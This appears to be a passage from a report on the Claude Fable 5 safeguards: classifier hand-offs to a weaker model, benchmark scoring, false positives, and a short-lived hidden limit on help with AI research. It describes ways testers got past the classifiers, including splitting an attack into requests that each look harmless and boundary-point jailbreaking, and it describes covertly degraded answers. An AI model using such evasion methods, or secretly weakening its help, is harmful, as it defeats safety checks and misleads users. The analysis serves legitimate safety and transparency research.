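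Artificial Analysis and Vals AI scored Fable 5's hand-offs differently. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a combination of ten tests, counted the answers from Opus 4.8 as part of Fable 5's score. Hand-offs affected about 8% of the tasks, most of them science questions, and Fable 5 came first. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with the hand-off and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The two scores were close on its overall index, at 75.14% with the hand-off and 74.92% without it. They were far apart on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Fable 5 ranked second with the hand-off (93.18%) and 94th without it (55.56%).

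The two GPQA scores provide a second estimate of false positives. They differ by 37.6 points because Opus 4.8 correctly answered questions that Fable 5's safeguards had stopped, so the safeguards must have stopped at least 37.6% of the exam questions.

A third organisation, which runs the Agents' Last Exam test of long professional tasks, separated its results by model. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. When Opus 4.8 took over for some or all of a task, the pass rate was 17.6%, and the combined rate was 22.0%. The difference doesn't measure how much the hand-off lowered quality, because the diverted tasks may have been harder. The three pass rates also imply that hand-offs affected about 15% of the scored tasks, but the testers reported refusals on about 35%, so the figures probably cover different sets of tasks.

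*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5's classifiers also blocked the tasks in ProgramBench, a programming test on which Mythos 5 scored 84% to 93% and Opus 4.8 scored 79% to 88%. A customer who chose Fable 5 for this kind of work because of the Mythos scores would have received the work of Opus 4.8.

Both ways of scoring are legitimate. A score that includes hand-offs estimates what a customer of the apps would receive, while one that counts blocks as failures estimates what a developer would receive with the default settings. Neither measures Fable 5 alone, and either can change whenever Anthropic adjusts the classifiers. A company choosing a model should therefore test it on its own requests and record how often the other model answers.

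The ARC Prize Foundation did not test Fable 5 because it relies on keeping its reasoning puzzles secret and declined to send them under Anthropic's data retention terms. Anthropic keeps all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

### OpenAI's two kinds of hand-off

OpenAI's customers have also asked which model was answering them. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI expected a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying, to handle these conversations more carefully.

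Many users objected, especially those who preferred the older GPT-4o and noticed its replies change partway through emotional conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switch was temporary and applied to individual messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Users of Anthropic's apps can see which model is active without asking.

In 2026, OpenAI added a hand-off in the other direction, to a less capable model. When its systems flagged a request to the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as a possible cybersecurity risk, GPT-5.2 answered instead. Users with legitimate security work could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity.

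The cybersecurity hand-off protects the public because the second model can do less. The distress hand-off is instead meant to help the user because the second model should respond better, so a false positive may do little more than slow the reply and change its tone. The legal assistant needs a second model that responds better rather than a less capable one. But the complaints about GPT-4o show that even a switch to a more careful model can feel like a loss to people who chose the first one for its manner.

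### A stricter classifier in July

The US government restricted the export of Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after the model became available. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards, had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, obtained code that demonstrated an attack. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

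Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Handing a request to a weaker model protects only against what that model can't or won't do. If the trigger had fired on these requests, they would have gone to Opus 4.8, which was able to do the work.

The company nevertheless trained the stricter classifier described earlier, which flags harmless coding requests more often, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It* (Harvey, 2026) describes developers' reactions to the relaunch as mixed.

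Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests, which it calls a "safety margin". A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary usually reaches something harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. This made the model less convenient for customers but better protected against jailbreaks, which explains why it could resist attackers so well while doing so badly on exam questions.

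After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and should not stop, in four groups:

| Group | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it | Block, until Anthropic can identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
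| Benign | Debugging | Allow, apart from occasional mistakes |

The list lets customers tell whether a hand-off was a mistake or followed policy. A programmer whose debugging request goes to Opus 4.8 can report it as a false positive. Reporting will not help professional network testers, because the policy is to hand off their requests. Anthropic offers them a verification programme that gives access to other models with fewer restrictions.

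### Narrower triggers from August

Anthropic had told users in June that it was adjusting the biology and cybersecurity classifiers to fire less often on harmless requests, according to a reply that Mowshowitz quotes. It asked them to report mistakes through a command in Claude Code or by giving the hand-off a thumbs-down in the apps.

The main improvement in biology came on 7 August, with a new classifier that reduced biology hand-offs by about 85% across Anthropic's products in the company's own testing. Fable 5 could now help people understand their symptoms or lab results, and could teach biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design still went to another model, by then Opus 5, so professional researchers gained much less than students and patients.

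Making the classifier worse could easily produce an 85% fall, so the figure should be reported with the share of dangerous requests that the classifier still catches. Anthropic states that it checked this and that the new version generally still fires on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not give a rate in the announcement.

Opus 5 itself has a cybersecurity trigger with the same two-stage design, which passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Opus 5 hands off requests less often than Fable 5, and that biology questions don't cause a hand-off because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in that field. The trigger checks everything the model reads, including files, search results and the output of connected tools, so a harmless request can be handed off because of something in a document the user has never read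 closely.

### Fable 5.1 and a slower pace

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes a more precise rule for cybersecurity. The model may look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled programs, which users receive. Defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't, so the rule favours defenders without requiring the trigger to classify requests by intent. A company can build a trigger more easily if it can find a visible difference like this between wanted and unwanted requests.

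Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch but more than Opus 5. It blocked much less defensive programming than Fable 5 did. Anthropic measured this by sampling real traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and having a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. This sample is better evidence than exam questions because it reflects what people actually ask for. But the result depends on the language model's labels, and people who do a lot of security work may already have learned to phrase their requests carefully.

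The choice of second model also became more deliberate. Fable 5.1 sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, even though Opus 5 is newer and better. On the Firefox test, Opus 5 produced working attacks in 52.4% of attempts, about six times the rate for Opus 4.8. Sending requests to Opus 5 would have given ordinary customers better answers but removed much of the protection. The best second model depends on the subject, and for biology it is Opus 5, which Anthropic considers safe enough in that area.

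Outside testers again found the safeguards hard to defeat. Gray Swan's automated attacker obtained useful information on 2 of 200 harmful or borderline questions. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on tasks that required a working attack. Its testers never obtained one from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they obtained one with the help of a weaker model. They split the work into requests that each looked harmless and did not reveal the overall aim to Fable 5.1. Requests that stated the aim set off the trigger.

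Anthropic notes that all the successful approaches needed a lot of manual work, and it expects that weaker models could have done as well without help. Still, the result points to a weakness in any trigger that judges one conversation at a time, whether it reads text or activations and whatever action follows. The legal assistant's customer could do something similar unintentionally by asking about deadlines, evidence and court fees in separate conversations. Each answer would be general information, but together they might amount to advice.

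In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a biology trigger that it knew was too broad, because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. By the autumn, its CEO, Amodei, was arguing for slower development. On 30 November 2026, he revealed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits. He writes that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developers use and how they test them.

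## The hidden interventions in Claude Fable 5 and the question of transparency

Anthropic designed one of Fable 5's original safeguards so that users would not notice it. If someone asked for help building a frontier AI model, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively and without notice. Anthropic named steering vectors as one method it might use, then replaced the whole design within days. The episode raises the question of who should be able to find out that a system has intervened, which is separate from questions of delay, cost and accuracy.

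### What Anthropic disclosed at launch

The launch announcement on 9 June listed the subjects that would cause a visible hand-off but did not mention the hidden safeguard, which Anthropic disclosed only in the 319-page system card. The safeguard covered tasks such as building the software for a model's main stage of training, running that training across many machines, and designing AI chips.

Anthropic feared that Fable 5 would speed up other developers who might not match its safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a ban does little to stop companies willing to break it.

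*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage saying that Anthropic would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on these requests "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT)". Fable 5 would not hand the requests to another model. PEFT trains a small set of extra weights, which a server could apply only to flagged requests.

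This wording only gives examples of possible methods, so it doesn't establish that Anthropic ever used steering. The revised card describes the launch version only as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which could mean any of those methods. Some later accounts are more definite than the evidence allows. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic would modify queries and use steering. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes a hidden hand-off to a weaker model, which the original card had ruled out.

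Anthropic published no measurements of the safeguard's effect, only an estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those few customers could be much larger than the average. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would affect up to 30% of their requests (0.03 / 0.1). If they were ten times as active as the average customer, it would affect up to 3%. The estimate doesn't cover how much worse the answers would be or how many of the affected requests would be harmless.

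The hidden safeguard also made one of the launch claims slightly wrong. Anthropic had said that Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5 in sessions without a hand-off. Those sessions included the ones with a hidden limit, which was meant to make Fable 5 perform worse.

### The objections and the reversal

Researchers began to object within hours, some of them to the restriction itself. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who argued that Anthropic was increasing its own power by using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, expected the limits to hold back medical research that depends on AI.

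Others objected mainly to the secrecy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that he could no longer trust the model for his own work. He accepted Anthropic's right to its visible safeguards, and asked why it did not use a classifier to send AI research requests to a weaker model too.

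Anthropic soon did almost that. On 10 June, a spokesperson told Goldman that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Anthropic would now visibly route flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and give API developers a reason for each refusal. Lambert praised the quick change but thought it did not fully restore trust. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

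Critics called the interventions "sabotage," but nobody has published evidence that Fable 5 deliberately put errors into a user's code. Anthropic had written that Claude would still respond helpfully. But the phrase "limit effectiveness" could cover anything from a less thorough answer to a worse training program, and users could not check which they were getting.

### What changed in the system card

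Anthropic revised the card on 11 June and listed the changes at the front. The section on the safeguard now describes a hand-off and no longer estimates how much traffic the safeguard affects.

Two of the changes are in an assessment of whether Claude might undermine research at other AI companies. Anthropic counts the safeguard as lowering that risk, because competitors have less reason to use Fable 5 for important research if it helps them less. Mowshowitz notes a tension between Anthropic checking that its model would not secretly undermine other companies' research and adding a system that secretly made it less useful for that research.

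Anthropic removed the word "further" from this assessment to make clear that the safeguard was no longer different in nature from the others. It also removed a footnote "about the alignment properties of models with a prior version of these safeguards". In the list of changes, Anthropic calls the footnote no longer relevant and doesn't reproduce it. The description suggests that Anthropic had considered whether the hidden safeguard affected how far the model could be considered aligned, meaning that the model reliably acts as people intend. This question was close to the critics' main complaint, so the footnote's text would have been more useful to them than a description.

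Anthropic kept a passage on model welfare, the possibility that an AI system has experiences or interests that matter morally. Early prototypes of the hidden safeguard had caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress, so Anthropic monitored the model's behaviour and probed its activations for distress. It reports that the launched version caused no more apparent distress than the model showed without the safeguard, but it gives no figures. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos*, doubts this result, partly because interviews with Claude before the launch included concerns about the safeguard. Those concerns are also weak evidence, because Mythos 5's output repeatedly includes requests that Anthropic not take its reports about itself at face value.

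The original passage seems to have been less reassuring about the hidden version. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, a summary of the 9 June card, reports that Anthropic did not expect to "fully resolve Claude's concerns" about the safeguard then in use. In the revised card, Anthropic writes that it had resolved the central concerns about the hidden version by launch, and it gives a similar caveat about the visible version. Both accounts can be true if smaller concerns remained.

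The reasoning failures are the most useful detail in the passage for a developer, even though Anthropic doesn't state which method caused them. Users would notice a model that keeps failing, so the effects of a hidden limit have to be mild enough to pass for ordinary mistakes. But a limit that mild may still leave a competitor with a lot of useful help.

### The case for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic argued that a visible safeguard gives attackers feedback, which lets them reword a request until it gets through. To catch the reworded versions, the company has to make the trigger broader, which also catches more harmless requests. If attackers can't tell when the trigger has fired, the company can make it narrower. Anthropic said that this had let it release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives.

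Automated attacks make the first step plausible. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a critical post on the forum LessWrong, cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK AI Security Institute. The method repeatedly alters a prompt, using only whether a classifier flagged each version, and can find universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers.

Hiding the result makes each step of such a search much more expensive. Suppose the full model completes 80% of an attacker's tasks and a hidden limit reduces this to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a wording that triggers the limit and one that doesn't, the attacker needs about 80 tasks with each:

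n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

When the notice is visible, one attempt with each wording may be enough. But a well-funded AI company could afford to run 160 tasks and score many of them automatically, for example by measuring how fast a training program runs. One commenter on the LessWrong post predicted that Chinese developers would learn to recognise the weakened answers within hours. Another doubted this, because outsiders had never seen the unrestricted model's work on such tasks. No one has published a test of either view.

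The same post raises the question of why Anthropic did not also hide its cybersecurity and biology safeguards, if hidden ones are harder to defeat. One possible answer is that handing a request to a second model limits an attacker to that model's knowledge, whereas a weakened Fable 5 still has all of its own and might reveal it in response to the right prompt. An uncertain reduction in quality may be enough to slow a competitor, but it would not reliably prevent someone from getting help with a biological weapon.

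Anthropic's prediction that visible safeguards would cause more false positives is reasonable, but the company published no false-positive rate for either the hidden or the visible version. Fable 5 went offline on 12 June, the day after Anthropic revised the card, so users had almost no time to compare the two.

### Why users need to know

A user who gets a poor answer from a model with a hidden safeguard can't tell whether the safeguard or an ordinary mistake caused it. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 questions about training models. The safeguard spoils 10 answers, and the model gets about 50 others wrong by itself. Any given poor answer then has about a 17% chance (10 / 60) of being caused by the safeguard, so the researcher can't assume interference but can't dismiss it either.

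The doubt also affects people whose requests never trigger the safeguard. The LessWrong poster and several friends who work on AI safety could not tell whether their research counted as frontier development, and they hesitated to use Fable 5. Mowshowitz argues that a visible safeguard affecting 0.3% of requests would do less harm than a hidden one affecting 0.03% if the hidden one made people suspicious about 3% of their requests. All of these figures except the 0.03% are invented. If a visible safeguard makes ten times as many mistakes as a hidden one, hiding it is better for innocent users only when one hidden mistake, plus the suspicion it causes, does less harm than ten visible ones.

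A hidden mistake is likely to do more harm than a visible one, because a researcher who sees a hand-off can check the answer more carefully, rephrase the question or use another company's model. One commenter whose debugging question was flagged as cybersecurity opened a new conversation, explained the mistake and got help from Fable 5. An attacker can do the same, which is Anthropic's reason for hiding the trigger.

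Secrecy also stops users from reporting false positives. Anthropic could review a sample of flagged requests itself, but its reviewers would not always know what a customer was trying to do. The LessWrong post adds that a company could widen a hidden safeguard over time, and outsiders might mistake the result for a general decline in the model.

Mowshowitz points out that every AI company already limits some answers in ways users can't see, because training discourages certain subjects and styles. This weakens the claim that Anthropic's intervention was entirely new. Still, users can recognise many trained limits when the model refuses or leaves something out, whereas Anthropic meant this intervention to go unnoticed.

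Anthropic disclosed the policy, though it could probably have kept it secret. If companies learn that disclosure brings only anger, they may publish less. But disclosing that a safeguard exists doesn't tell users when it is active, and a researcher would have needed to know that to decide whether to trust a particular answer.

For the legal assistant, the argument for hiding the intervention hardly applies, because few customers are trying to defeat the trigger. Hiding it could also do serious harm, since a customer who receives a deliberately vague answer about the deposit might take it for the best available and miss a deadline. If the assistant instead says that it can't advise on individual cases, the customer knows to ask someone else.

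### Secrecy is a choice

Anthropic named both steering vectors and prompt modification in its description of a hidden safeguard, but a developer can hide or announce either one. The beverage demonstration described at the start of this report inserted an instruction that the user never saw. A server that steers an answer can easily display "We adjusted this answer because your question appears to ask for legal advice", since the software already detects when the trigger fires.

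A company can also hide the other actions, by disguising a block as a technical fault or by passing a request to another model under the first model's name. A second commenter on the LessWrong post was switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper, and thought the work was so good that they learned of the change only from the notice.

Some of these interventions are easier for a company to hide than others. A block is the hardest to hide because the customer gets no answer. A model may reveal an instruction added to its prompt if a user asks about it, but steering adds no text for the model to reveal. That is a reason to require companies to give notice when they use steering, though steering can also be used openly.

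### Three kinds of transparency

Transparency can mean that users are told about an intervention, that the developer can inspect the reason for it, or that outside testers can evaluate the system. A design may provide one of these without the others. The developer here is whoever builds the application, which may run on another company's model.

| Action | Notice to the user | Reason the developer can inspect | Evaluation by outside testers |
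|---|---|---|---|
| Steer | Poor unless the application adds a label, because the answer looks ordinary | Fair: a log can hold the score, vector and strength, but the vector's numbers don't explain its effect | Hardest: testers need the weights or a way to switch steering off |
| Change the prompt | Poor unless the application adds a label, though the model may mention the instruction | Best: the log can hold the exact words | Good if the company publishes the text and its triggers, because testers can add the text themselves |
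| Block | Best: the customer sees that there is no answer, though a false explanation can mislead | Good: the system can return a category | Good for counting blocks, but testers can't see what the model would have answered |
| Hand off | Poor unless the application names the model | Good: the system can return a category and the second model's name | Good if every answer identifies its model, because testers can also test the second model alone |

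These ratings apply only if the company cooperates. A developer who rents a model can inspect only what the provider returns, so if the provider steers the model secretly, the developer learns no more than the customer does. With its original safeguard, Anthropic did not disclose when it intervened in a request or why. After the change, it disclosed both, as it already did for Fable 5's other hand-offs.

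Outside evaluation improved less. Testers need the same model without a safeguard to measure how much the safeguard weakens it, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. They also need the system to stay the same during testing, and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic does not guarantee this.

Visible notices that a safeguard has fired let outsiders investigate what triggers it without the company's help. In *Fable and Mythos*, Mowshowitz collects reports from users who suspected that Fable 5's classifiers fired when the model itself expressed anger. One user asked the model to trigger the classifiers deliberately, which failed, and then provoked the model until they fired. A few conversations can't establish the cause, but the user could not have seen whether either attempt worked if the safeguard had been hidden.

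A company could also let outsiders evaluate its interventions while keeping each one hidden from the user. It could give a body such as the UK AI Security Institute access to the model with and without the safeguard, and allow the institute to publish how often the trigger fires by mistake and how much the answers deteriorate. Attackers would get no feedback on individual requests. The public would have an independent estimate of the harm, but a researcher who received a suspicious answer would still not know whether the safeguard had caused it.
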